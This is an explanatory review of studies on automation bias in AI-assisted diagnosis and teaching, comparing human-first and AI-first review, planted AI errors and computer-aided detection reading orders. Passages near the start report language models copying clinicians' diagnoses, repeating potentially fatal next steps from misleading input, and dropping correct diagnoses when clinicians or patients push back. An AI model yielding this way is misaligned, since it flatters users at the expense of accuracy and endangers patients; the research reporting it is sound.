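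The researchers checked 58 AI responses, 29 from each group. In the human-first group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of responses. To see how much overlap would occur if the AI had not seen the physician's answer, the researchers compared these physicians' diagnoses with the AI's lists from the AI-first group. They found complete overlap in only 3 percent of comparisons. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss.

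The human-first physicians were therefore often reading a second opinion that partly repeated their own, which may be one reason they did slightly worse than the AI-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps. The repetition also makes agreement misleading, because an AI that has copied a diagnosis adds no evidence for it. Yet 97 percent of the human-first physicians said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

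In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) examined this drift in 21 configurations of eight language models, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first diagnosed the case from the description alone. It then received the same description with a clinician's diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, and another omitted it.

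When the clinician's list was good, at least three diagnoses from it appeared in the model's answer 93.5 percent of the time, up from 65.8 percent when the model worked alone. The correct diagnosis also appeared more often, by an average of 20 percentage points. Some of this gain must be copying, since the correct diagnosis was in the text the model received.

The misleading lists made the models worse by 5.4 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 points less often after reading a misleading list, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning mode off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it on. Newer models may be less affected, but a hospital can't assume that its own model is resistant.

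The misleading clinician also proposed next steps that could harm the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated at least once 78 percent of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11 percent. Keeping only the steps that a model proposed in more than half of its runs cut the average share across all models from 32 to 5 percent and retained 73 percent of the helpful steps. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident was another partial remedy. In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way, it restored most or all of the lost accuracy without reducing the benefit of good input.

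The simplest remedy is to keep the physician's answer out of the AI's input. For models that tend to conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the AI produces its diagnoses before anyone enters the clinician's reasoning. The AI can finish its list while the physician is still writing, and the system can hide the list until she has saved her answer, so this workflow is compatible with human-first review. If the hospital also wants the AI to criticise her reasoning, it can send her answer to the AI after storing the original list. The software used with the dogs' X-rays did not have this problem because it worked only from the image.

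An AI that reaches its own diagnosis first can still abandon it when a clinician disagrees. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, simulated clinicians argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o gave up its correct diagnosis 97 percent of the time. Models that were less likely to give up a correct diagnosis were often also less likely to correct a wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up its correct diagnosis only about 6 percent of the time, but when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right answer, it accepted the correction only about 27 percent of the time.

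The user's stated role also affects how readily a model gives in. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that in longer conversations, the odds of a model accepting a false medical claim were 2.6 times as high when the user was a physician as when the user was a layperson. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports that patients influence models too. When simulated patients disagreed with them, models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7 percent of conversations. In nearly half of those changes, the model moved to a third diagnosis that the patient had not suggested.

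### Other trials with professionals

In an experiment by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, published as *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when they judged before seeing the AI's advice, less accurate ones when they saw the advice first, and the least accurate without AI. Physicians who judged first processed the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasons, and were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, the opposite of what happened with the veterinary radiologists.

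The physicians thought aloud while they worked so that the researchers could study their reasoning. Having to explain each step may have discouraged them from dismissing the AI's advice without reading it, as some of the veterinary radiologists seem to have done. If so, human-first review may work better when clinicians must respond to the AI's reasons in the second step.

The better order can also depend on the difficulty of the case. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from video in both orders. Judging first led to useful reflection on cases of medium difficulty but could worsen performance on hard ones. Seeing the AI's output first risked automation bias on simpler cases.

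The researchers attribute the trouble with hard cases to professional identity. An expert who has already given a diagnosis may take the AI's disagreement as a challenge to her authority. The puzzle-solvers studied by Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, held on less firmly to answers they were unsure of, perhaps because they had no reputation for solving puzzles to protect.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found that the human-first order brought doctors closer to the AI. They used 82 difficult cases of hormone-related disease and an AI called PULSE, which combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. PULSE ranked the right diagnosis first in 57 percent of cases. Working alone, junior specialists did so in 35 percent and residents, who are still in training, in 23 percent.

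Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again after reading the output of PULSE, an AI system. Another three junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, at 48 to 56 percent for the human-first doctors and 45 to 62 percent for the AI-first doctors. But either the doctor or PULSE, but not both, was right in 6 to 15 percent of cases in the human-first group, compared with 12 to 37 percent in the AI-first group.

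This is weak evidence about order because Huang and colleagues do not say they assigned doctors at random, and the AI-first group included less experienced people. Their measure also counts a doctor and PULSE as aligned when both were wrong, even if their diagnoses differed. Still, the human-first specialists corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their initial mistakes after reading PULSE's output, far more than the veterinary radiologists did. These specialists had good reason to rely on PULSE, since it was much better than they were at diagnosing rare diseases.

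The clearest test of order with both good and bad advice comes from education. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to the human-first order, the AI-first order or no AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI's recommendations were right in six scenarios and misleading in the other six. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The good advice warned against treating the student's silence as lack of interest, while the misleading advice treated it that way.

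| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both right, after right advice | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Plan and reason both right, after misleading advice | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 46.8% | 25.8% |

Yan's design also addresses a weakness of the earlier experiments, in which only the human-first group had a second attempt. In Yan's experiment, the AI-first group and the group without AI also answered twice, with a prompt to reread the scenario in between, so a second attempt alone can't explain the human-first group's advantage. When the advice was misleading, the AI-first group did worse than the group without AI, while the human-first group did about as well as the group without AI.

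Human-first review gained 16.2 points when the advice was wrong and lost 1 point when it was right. As a rough estimate, it would therefore give better final decisions if the AI is right less than about 94 percent of the time. But the loss with correct advice is uncertain. At the unfavourable end of Yan's confidence interval, it would be about 12 points, and the threshold would fall to about 57 percent. The estimate also assumes that people treat a reliable AI the way these trainees treated one that was wrong half the time.

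## Experiments that plant wrong AI advice

AI errors are often too rare to study as they occur. If software is wrong on 5 percent of films, a radiologist would have to read about 240 to see 12 errors. Researchers therefore plant errors in diagnoses, data labels and drafted messages to see whether reviewers catch them. Some researchers invent the errors, while others collect mistakes that a real system has made and show reviewers far more of them than they would see at work.

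In these experiments, the AI is wrong unusually often, and reviewers may notice and become more careful than usual. Their overall accuracy also depends on how many errors the researchers chose to include, so it doesn't predict accuracy in a clinic. Their responses to the wrong advice are more informative, although an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own mistakes.

Yan's experiment with trainee teachers planted misleading AI advice and varied whether they judged before or after seeing the advice. Most experiments that plant wrong advice show everyone the advice from the start, so they measure how strongly it sways people in AI-first review, but not whether judging first would reduce that effect.

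### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

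The last column of the table combines the two rates in the proportions of those 40 mammograms.

| Experience | Readers | Right, after a correct suggestion | Right, after a wrong suggestion | Right, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Copying every suggestion | – | 100% | 0% | 70% |

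The drop from about 80 to 20 percent is larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did, because the 80 percent includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave. No radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60 percent right by themselves, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20. Sánchez classes findings from trials without the necessary comparison as signals for further research, which fairly describes the 60-point drop.

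Some of the trust was also reasonable. Suppose a radiologist initially treats every AI accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then sees ten correct suggestions in a row. She should expect the next one to be correct with probability 11/12, or about 92 percent. In the experiment, only 70 percent of the suggestions that followed were correct. Her trust would be a sensible response to misleading evidence, at least until she began to notice errors.

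But the radiologists could also judge from the mammogram itself, and the very experienced ones did so more. When the suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that leads to unnecessary follow-up. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, though, and they may have differed from the others in more than experience.

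The inexperienced radiologists would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. They rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones, so they had trouble telling the two apart.

### False alarms on brain scans

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and bleed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in an artery, as an aneurysm. It had made these mistakes in routine use.

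The researchers first showed the radiologists five correct examples, partly to build trust. They also told the radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images, which is the strictest form of AI-first review. The radiologists rated each place from "certainly not present" to "certainly present" and could recommend a follow-up scan. The table covers only the false alarms. Each group of three radiologists gave 30 ratings with the AI and 30 without.

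| Experience | "Certainly not present", without AI | "Certainly not present", with AI | MRI follow-up, without AI | MRI follow-up, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The inexperienced radiologists changed most, and the very experienced ones as a group did not change. But the inexperienced radiologists also gained most from the AI. They found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and 100 percent with it. With the AI, the three of them together found about 11 more aneurysms and recommended 12 more MRI scans for false alarms.

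That trade-off looks good only because aneurysms were so common in this set, which had 12 in 20 scans. Kim and colleagues estimate that 2 percent of people have one, and say that AI typically detects 91.2 percent of aneurysms and clears 83.5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, the AI would then raise about 18 true alarms and 162 false ones, so one alarm in ten would be real. Kim and colleagues report a slightly higher share, one in nine. An inexperienced radiologist who followed up most alarms would order many unnecessary scans.

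Automation bias doesn't explain all of this deference to the AI. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Human-first review wouldn't remove that pressure, and might increase it, because a recorded "no aneurysm" followed by an ignored alarm would look bad in court if the patient later had a bleed.

The experiment compares AI-first review with no AI, and the comparison is fair because each session mixed scans with and without the AI. It does not include human-first readings. The unaided ratings show that the inexperienced radiologists' first answer would have been "certainly not present" in most cases, but it is unknown whether they would have kept that answer once the mark appeared.

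### Cancers the software missed

Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed the AI had been built to miss very little, and worried little about what it might overlook. Kim and colleagues did not test whether that trust led to omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tested this with mammograms, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

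Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often on those 14 cases when the AI was on (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47), and for slightly less time. These changes seem too small to account for the 32-point drop. Readers probably saw many of the same spots but judged them less suspicious because the software had not marked them.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect from those in the aneurysm study. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent. This may be because the software marked anything scoring 10 or more out of 100 and showed the score with each mark, so a low score could reassure a reader who was already worried about the spot. On one normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, the number of readers who flagged something fell from six to two.

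*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same pattern in a larger set of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists read the mammograms in pairs, first without AI and six weeks later with it, and discussed any that either had flagged. The researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, so the AI made only its usual mistakes.

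| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, out of 379 | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 379 | 124 | 53 |
| Right decisions, out of 758 | 562 (74%) | 610 (80%) |

Final accuracy rose by 6 points, but the radiologists missed 23 more cancers, because they dropped 39 that they had found without the AI and caught only 16 that they had missed. They most often changed their minds about mammograms they had considered only mildly suspicious. They were also more likely to drop a finding with a subtle sign, such as a distortion in the tissue, than one with a clear sign, such as specks of calcium.

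In both mammogram studies, readers always did the unaided reading first, so practice or a growing sense of how many cancers the set contained could explain part of the change. The six-week gap also means that neither study tested human-first review, because a reader who has forgotten her first answer can't weigh it against the AI's.

### A diagnosis with a picture to explain it

*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 30 cases of suspected retinal disease. For ten cases, the optometrists saw only the scan and basic patient information. For another ten, they also saw the AI's diagnosis, and for the last ten, they saw the diagnosis and a coloured overlay marking features the AI had detected. The researchers chose cases in which the AI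 had been wrong or undecided, rather than inventing errors.

The optometrists were right in 81 percent of cases without AI, 75 percent with the diagnosis, and 68 percent with both the diagnosis and the overlay. The two AI formats reduced accuracy in different ways.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was right | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
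| Gave the AI's own wrong diagnosis | 58 of 90 | 53 of 90 |

When the optometrists saw only the AI's diagnosis, most of their mistakes were commission errors. Adding the overlay did not increase these, but it led optometrists to reject more of the AI's correct diagnoses. On one healthy retina, for example, the overlay coloured in small, medically unimportant traces of a membrane, and seven optometrists rejected the AI's correct diagnosis and diagnosed a membrane. Yet the optometrists reported more trust in the AI when they could see the overlay.

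These differences are uncertain. Each format had its own ten cases, which were the same for every optometrist, so the overlay's cases may have been harder, although the researchers tried to match them. The right answers were also debatable, because each came from one ophthalmologist's examination and some specialists might also have called the traces a membrane. When the researchers left out three cases of this condition, the difference between having no AI and seeing the AI's diagnosis was no longer statistically significant.

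More experienced optometrists trusted the AI less and felt more confident than less experienced ones, but they did no better, unlike the more experienced radiologists in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. This may be because many of the optometrists' cases were hard even for specialists, so experience was less help in rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

The optometrists saw the three formats in different orders, but the experiment didn't vary whether they judged each scan before or after seeing the AI's output, so it can't show whether judging first would have helped. It does suggest that what the screen shows alongside an answer can matter as much as the answer.

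### Pathologists and the test for bias

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts estimated the share of tumour cells first alone and later with an AI. The AI was a working system whose errors were real rather than planted. It was quite accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7 percent of all assisted estimates. The share of wrong advice that experts followed must be higher, because the AI was on the correct side of the line in many of the 560.

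However, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they weren't under time pressure. Both results can be true because AI advice can move most estimates closer to the truth and still push a few across the 25 percent line in the wrong direction.

To measure anchoring, the researchers predicted each expert's assisted estimate from the expert's earlier estimate, which got a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimate, which got 0.44. If the AI and the expert are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight on the AI is 0.5. This AI was probably at least as good as the experts, because its estimate was closer to the truth in 297 cases and further away in 234. By this test, a weight of 0.44 is no sign of bias and may even be slightly too low.

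A bias could still show up as equal trust in good and bad advice, and Rosbach and colleagues checked for this too. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was the better one and 0.30 when it was the worse one, so they did not follow it blindly. The researchers point out that the experts never ignored bad advice altogether, but even a perfectly rational reviewer follows some of it.

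The split probably exaggerates the experts' skill at telling good advice from bad. The AI's estimate tends to be better than the expert's when the expert's first attempt was unusually poor. A second attempt would then usually be closer to the truth even without help, and so closer to the AI's estimate. Part of the 0.74 may come from this improvement rather than from the AI's advice.

The evidence on time pressure is also weaker than it first appears. The experts had a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and a separate test suggested the rise was more than chance. The number of right answers overturned was 19 out of 280 in both conditions. Those answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 answers per condition and widely varying errors, the 8-point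 gap could easily be chance.

Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI somewhat less. For each step up a four-step scale of experience, reliance fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower reliance could mean less harm from bad advice or less benefit from good advice.

The assisted round was effectively AI-first, because the experts made a fresh estimate with the AI's number in view. Each expert had judged alone two weeks earlier, as in human-first review, but those estimates served as a baseline for the researchers and did little or nothing to protect the experts from the AI's influence.

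### Training and nudges

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch proposed several remedies, none of which changes the order of review. They include teaching users about the system's reasoning process, showing them its confidence levels, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Later trials have tested a remedy similar to each of these on physicians, using written cases.

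*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

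Physicians who received AI recommendations containing errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The errors affected the recommendations for only half of the cases, so if scores on the other half were unchanged, scores on the affected cases were about 28 points lower. As in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the comparison group received correct advice, so the difference includes both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of correct advice.

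The effect was therefore still large after twenty hours of training. Because everyone in the trial had the training, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect.

A short lecture did not solve the problem for students either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students but worsened for 26, even though all of them had judged first. Students in both groups rated the AI's influence higher than those whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had changed their answers but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

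Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an on-screen warning with 72 physicians who had AI training. The physicians evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. The warning combined a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test with a rating for each recommendation. The rating, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour, averaged the assessments of three AI models from different families. A control group saw the recommendations without the warning.

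The physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The preprint's abstract gives only a single score for all six cases, which can't show how many more errors the physicians caught or whether they also rejected more correct recommendations. The trial also can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light.

Planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. When researchers alter a correct recommendation, three other models are likely to flag the error, because nothing in particular would lead them to make the same mistake. When ChatGPT gets a case wrong by itself, the case is often hard, so the other models may get it wrong too, and the light could be green for a wrong answer. A test on ChatGPT's natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

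In both physician trials, participants decided whether and when to look at the recommendation. Some may have worked out a diagnosis first and others may have opened ChatGPT's answer immediately, so the results may mix the two orders. A hospital could combine a traffic light with human-first review, but neither trial shows whether the combination would work better than either alone.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

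Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied what physicians read about responsibility. The 96 physicians in China each diagnosed ten written cases, seeing advice from GPT-5.2 after each diagnosis. They could revise a diagnosis if the advice disagreed with it. Every group therefore used human-first review. The researchers planted no errors in the advice.

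At the start, one group was told that the physician bore full responsibility, and another that the physician and the AI's developers shared it equally. A "dynamic" group saw prompts about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received neither the statement nor the prompts.

| Group | Final diagnoses right | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
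| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. This counts against the simplest version of Dratsch's suggestion about accountability, though a sentence on a screen is a weak substitute for a real risk of being sued. The equal-responsibility group was less accurate than the control group, possibly by chance, and its members were clearly worse at judging how likely they were to be right.

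The dynamic group's 12.5-point lead over the control group is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. Liu and Wu favour the explanation that a prompt at the moment of disagreement makes physicians check the case again, but they did not measure this directly. Physicians in both the dynamic and equal groups revised their diagnoses more often than those in the control group, but accuracy rose in the dynamic group and seemed to fall in the equal group. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so the gain could come from catching its errors, accepting more of its correct advice, or both.

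The result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it. Each group had only 24 physicians. The paper describes simple randomisation, which would very rarely leave exactly 24 people in each of four groups after nine exclusions, so recruitment probably followed some further rule. The procedure also moved to the next case whenever the physician and the AI agreed, so a wrong diagnosis they shared was not rechecked. This also happened when death-certificate coders made the same mistake.

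If the result holds up, how a hospital handles disagreements could matter more than whether physicians judge before or after seeing the AI's advice. All four groups judged first, and their final accuracy ranged from about 50 to 72 percent. That gap is much larger than the difference between the two orders in most experiments that compared them. Liu and Wu warn that the effect might fade over time, because physicians can stop noticing a prompt that appears at every disagreement.

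## Medical imaging software read before, during or after the human look

Radiologists were comparing orders of review more than a decade before the experiments with online workers began. They used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on a medical image. A radiologist can look at the marks after searching the image herself, while searching it, or instead of searching it.

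### Three uses for the same marks

When CAD is a second reader, the radiologist searches the whole image without CAD marks, then turns the marks on and decides whether to change her findings. This is human-first review if she records her findings before the marks appear. When CAD is a concurrent reader, she sees the marks while she searches, which is AI-first review. When CAD is a first reader, she looks only at the marked places and accepts or rejects each one, which is the most extreme form of AI-first review.

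Second reading protects the radiologist's own search but takes two passes. Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, suggested that the second pass was one reason hospitals had been slow to adopt CAD for lung scans. Concurrent reading takes one pass, but the marks may draw the radiologist's attention away from unmarked places. First reading saves the most time, but the radiologist can't catch what the software misses. On the invented chest X-ray, a radiologist who checked only the box on the rib would miss the nodule behind the heart.

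In *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), Gleeson, Revel and colleagues wrote that makers had validated most commercial systems as second or concurrent readers, and that regulators had not yet licensed any AI as a first reader. Researchers do not always use these terms the same way. Nair and colleagues used "concurrent" for a procedure in which the radiologist judges every mark and then searches for anything unmarked. Other researchers call this procedure a first reading by the software followed by a human search.

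### Polyps in the colon

Much of the evidence comes from CT colonography, in which radiologists search a scan of the inflated bowel for polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). The software in these studies dates from the 2000s and early 2010s, so its accuracy is now only of historical interest.

For *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection* (2011), Steve Halligan and colleagues asked 16 experienced radiologists to read scans of 112 patients three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists read each scan without computer-aided detection (CAD), with CAD as a second reader and with CAD as a concurrent reader, in random order. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (2015), Boone, Mallett and colleagues reanalysed data from 102 of these patients and added results from ten radiologists new to CT colonography, who had read the same scans unaided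 and with concurrent CAD. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with polyps whom the readers identified, and specificity is the share of patients without polyps whom they cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, unaided | 57.5% | 91.0% | 7.9 |
| Experienced, concurrent CAD | 62.1% | 88.3% | 8.7 |
| Experienced, second-reader CAD | 64.4% | 89.0% | – |
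| New to the scan, unaided | 39.1% | 94.1% | 11.2 |
| New to the scan, concurrent CAD | 53.2% | 88.0% | 8.9 |

Halligan and colleagues concluded that concurrent CAD was less effective than second-reader CAD, but the difference is small, about one more patient found among the 56 who had polyps. In the original analysis, sensitivity rose by 7.0 points with second-reader CAD (confidence interval 4.0 to 9.8) and by 4.5 points with concurrent CAD (0.8 to 8.2), and the intervals overlap heavily. For polyps of 6 mm or more, only the second-reader gain was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two gains differ.

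The newcomers gained far more from the marks, and they got faster while the experienced readers got slower. Boone and colleagues suspected that the newcomers paid less attention to unmarked stretches of bowel, but practice could explain some of the increase in speed because the newcomers always did the unaided round first. Even with the marks, the newcomers found fewer patients than the experienced readers did without them.

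The software was poor by current standards. According to AuntMinnie's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity*, it found 69 of the 132 polyps and put an average of 13.6 false marks on each patient's scans, or about 22 for every polyp it found. The experienced readers must have rejected nearly all the false marks, since their specificity hardly fell. Radiologists have little reason to trust marks like these, so the results are weak evidence of how much they would defer to an AI that is usually right.

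Two smaller studies also found concurrent reading faster, but they don't settle whether it is as accurate. In *CT colonography* (2008), Taylor, Charman and colleagues had ten radiologists read 25 scans in both orders, six weeks apart. Concurrent reading took 2.9 minutes less per scan. It also lowered the odds of finding a polyp by 24 percent, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On a summary score that also counts false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, concurrent reading scored slightly higher, 0.88 compared with 0.86.

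In *CT colonography*, Mang, Bogoni and colleagues (2014) also found that concurrent reading was faster and had a slightly higher summary score (0.864 versus 0.853). Their study used seven moderately experienced radiologists and 70 scans. The radiologists always did the concurrent round last, at least four weeks after the other, so practice may have improved the concurrent results.

### Software first, then a quick human search

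Iussich, Correale and colleagues (2014), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Computed Tomographic Colonography Screening*, tested a compromise in which the radiologist first accepts or rejects every mark, then quickly scrolls through the whole scan for anything the software missed. They compared this with second-reader CAD on 182 people with positive stool tests, 93 of whom had a cancer or an adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) of at least 6 mm.

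Two radiologists read each person's scan, one in each order. The researchers also recorded the findings halfway through each procedure, which gave them results for unaided reading and for first-reader CAD without the extra search.

| | Patients with disease found, out of 93 | Patients without disease cleared, out of 89 | Right decisions, out of 182 | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 74 | 83 | 157 (86%) | 318 |
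| Second-reader CAD | 80 | 80 | 160 (88%) | 496 |
| First-reader CAD only | 79 | 83 | 162 (89%) | 261 |
| First-reader CAD, then quick search | 83 | 81 | 164 (90%) | 378 |

The quick search took just under two minutes and identified four more patients. It also found two cancers, out of 13 in the whole group, that the software had not marked. One of the cancers the software missed was 33 mm across. Regge, Iussich and colleagues (2014), in *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, explain that CAD typically does not target large masses, so some of what it misses is easy for a human to see. They chose the quick-search procedure for a large screening trial.

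Chance is very unlikely to explain the 118 seconds saved compared with second-reader CAD, but it could explain the three extra patients. The study was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in sensitivity. Two of the researchers worked for the software's maker, which partly funded the study.

Iussich and colleagues also had data on whether marks narrow readers' search. Readers had about five times the odds of missing a polyp if the software had not marked it. This difference was about the same whether or not they saw the marks first, so seeing them first was probably not the main cause. Unmarked polyps may be harder to see. Of the 24 growths the software left unmarked, seven were invisible on the scan even to someone who knew they were there.

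The time saved depends on how many marks the radiologist has to judge. In an earlier test of the quick-search procedure, Regge (2013), in *CT colonography*, reported an average of 239 seconds per patient, compared with 243 for unaided reading. The procedure was clearly faster only for patients with 20 marks or fewer, taking 187 seconds compared with 220.

### Lung nodules and mammograms

There is too little data to say which reading order works best for finding lung nodules on CT. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven reader studies published between 2010 and 2022. It pooled the three studies with usable counts and estimated that software raised sensitivity by about 14 percentage points. Sensitivity with software ranged from 38 to 86 percent in the second-reader studies, where radiologists read the scan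 before seeing the software's output, and from 80 to 84 percent in the concurrent studies, where they saw the output while reading. These ranges are weak evidence about order because the second-reader studies included much older software.

The pooled changes in reading time are in the expected directions but very uncertain. Second reading added 78 seconds per scan, with a confidence interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. Concurrent reading saved 11 seconds, with an interval of about eight minutes either way. Singh and colleagues warn that these intervals are probably too narrow, because their analysis could not account for the same radiologists reading the same scans twice.

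Nair and colleagues found a larger time saving when people, rather than software, made the marks. In a UK lung screening trial, trained radiographers (the staff who take the scans) marked nodules, and four radiologists judged those marks before searching for others. Compared with reading alone, the radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 77.5 to 90.8 percent, and their average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. False detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. The reading times exclude the radiographers' work, and each radiologist read different scans with each method. Still, the gain shows that early marks from a colleague can also help a great deal.

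In mammography, a large 2008 study by Gilbert and colleagues tested whether computer-aided detection (CAD) could replace a second human reader. The systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* gives the results for 28,204 women. One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two human readers found 7.06. The reader with CAD recalled 3.9 percent of women for more tests, compared with 3.4 percent for the pair, a difference of about 140 women. The readers were all experienced, so the result may not hold for less experienced staff.

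### Reading time and eye movements with newer AI

Recent studies have found opposite effects of AI on reading time, even for the same task. In the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues, where radiologists looked at the AI's marks first, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), the AI slowed both radiologists. The junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior's from 89 to 103.

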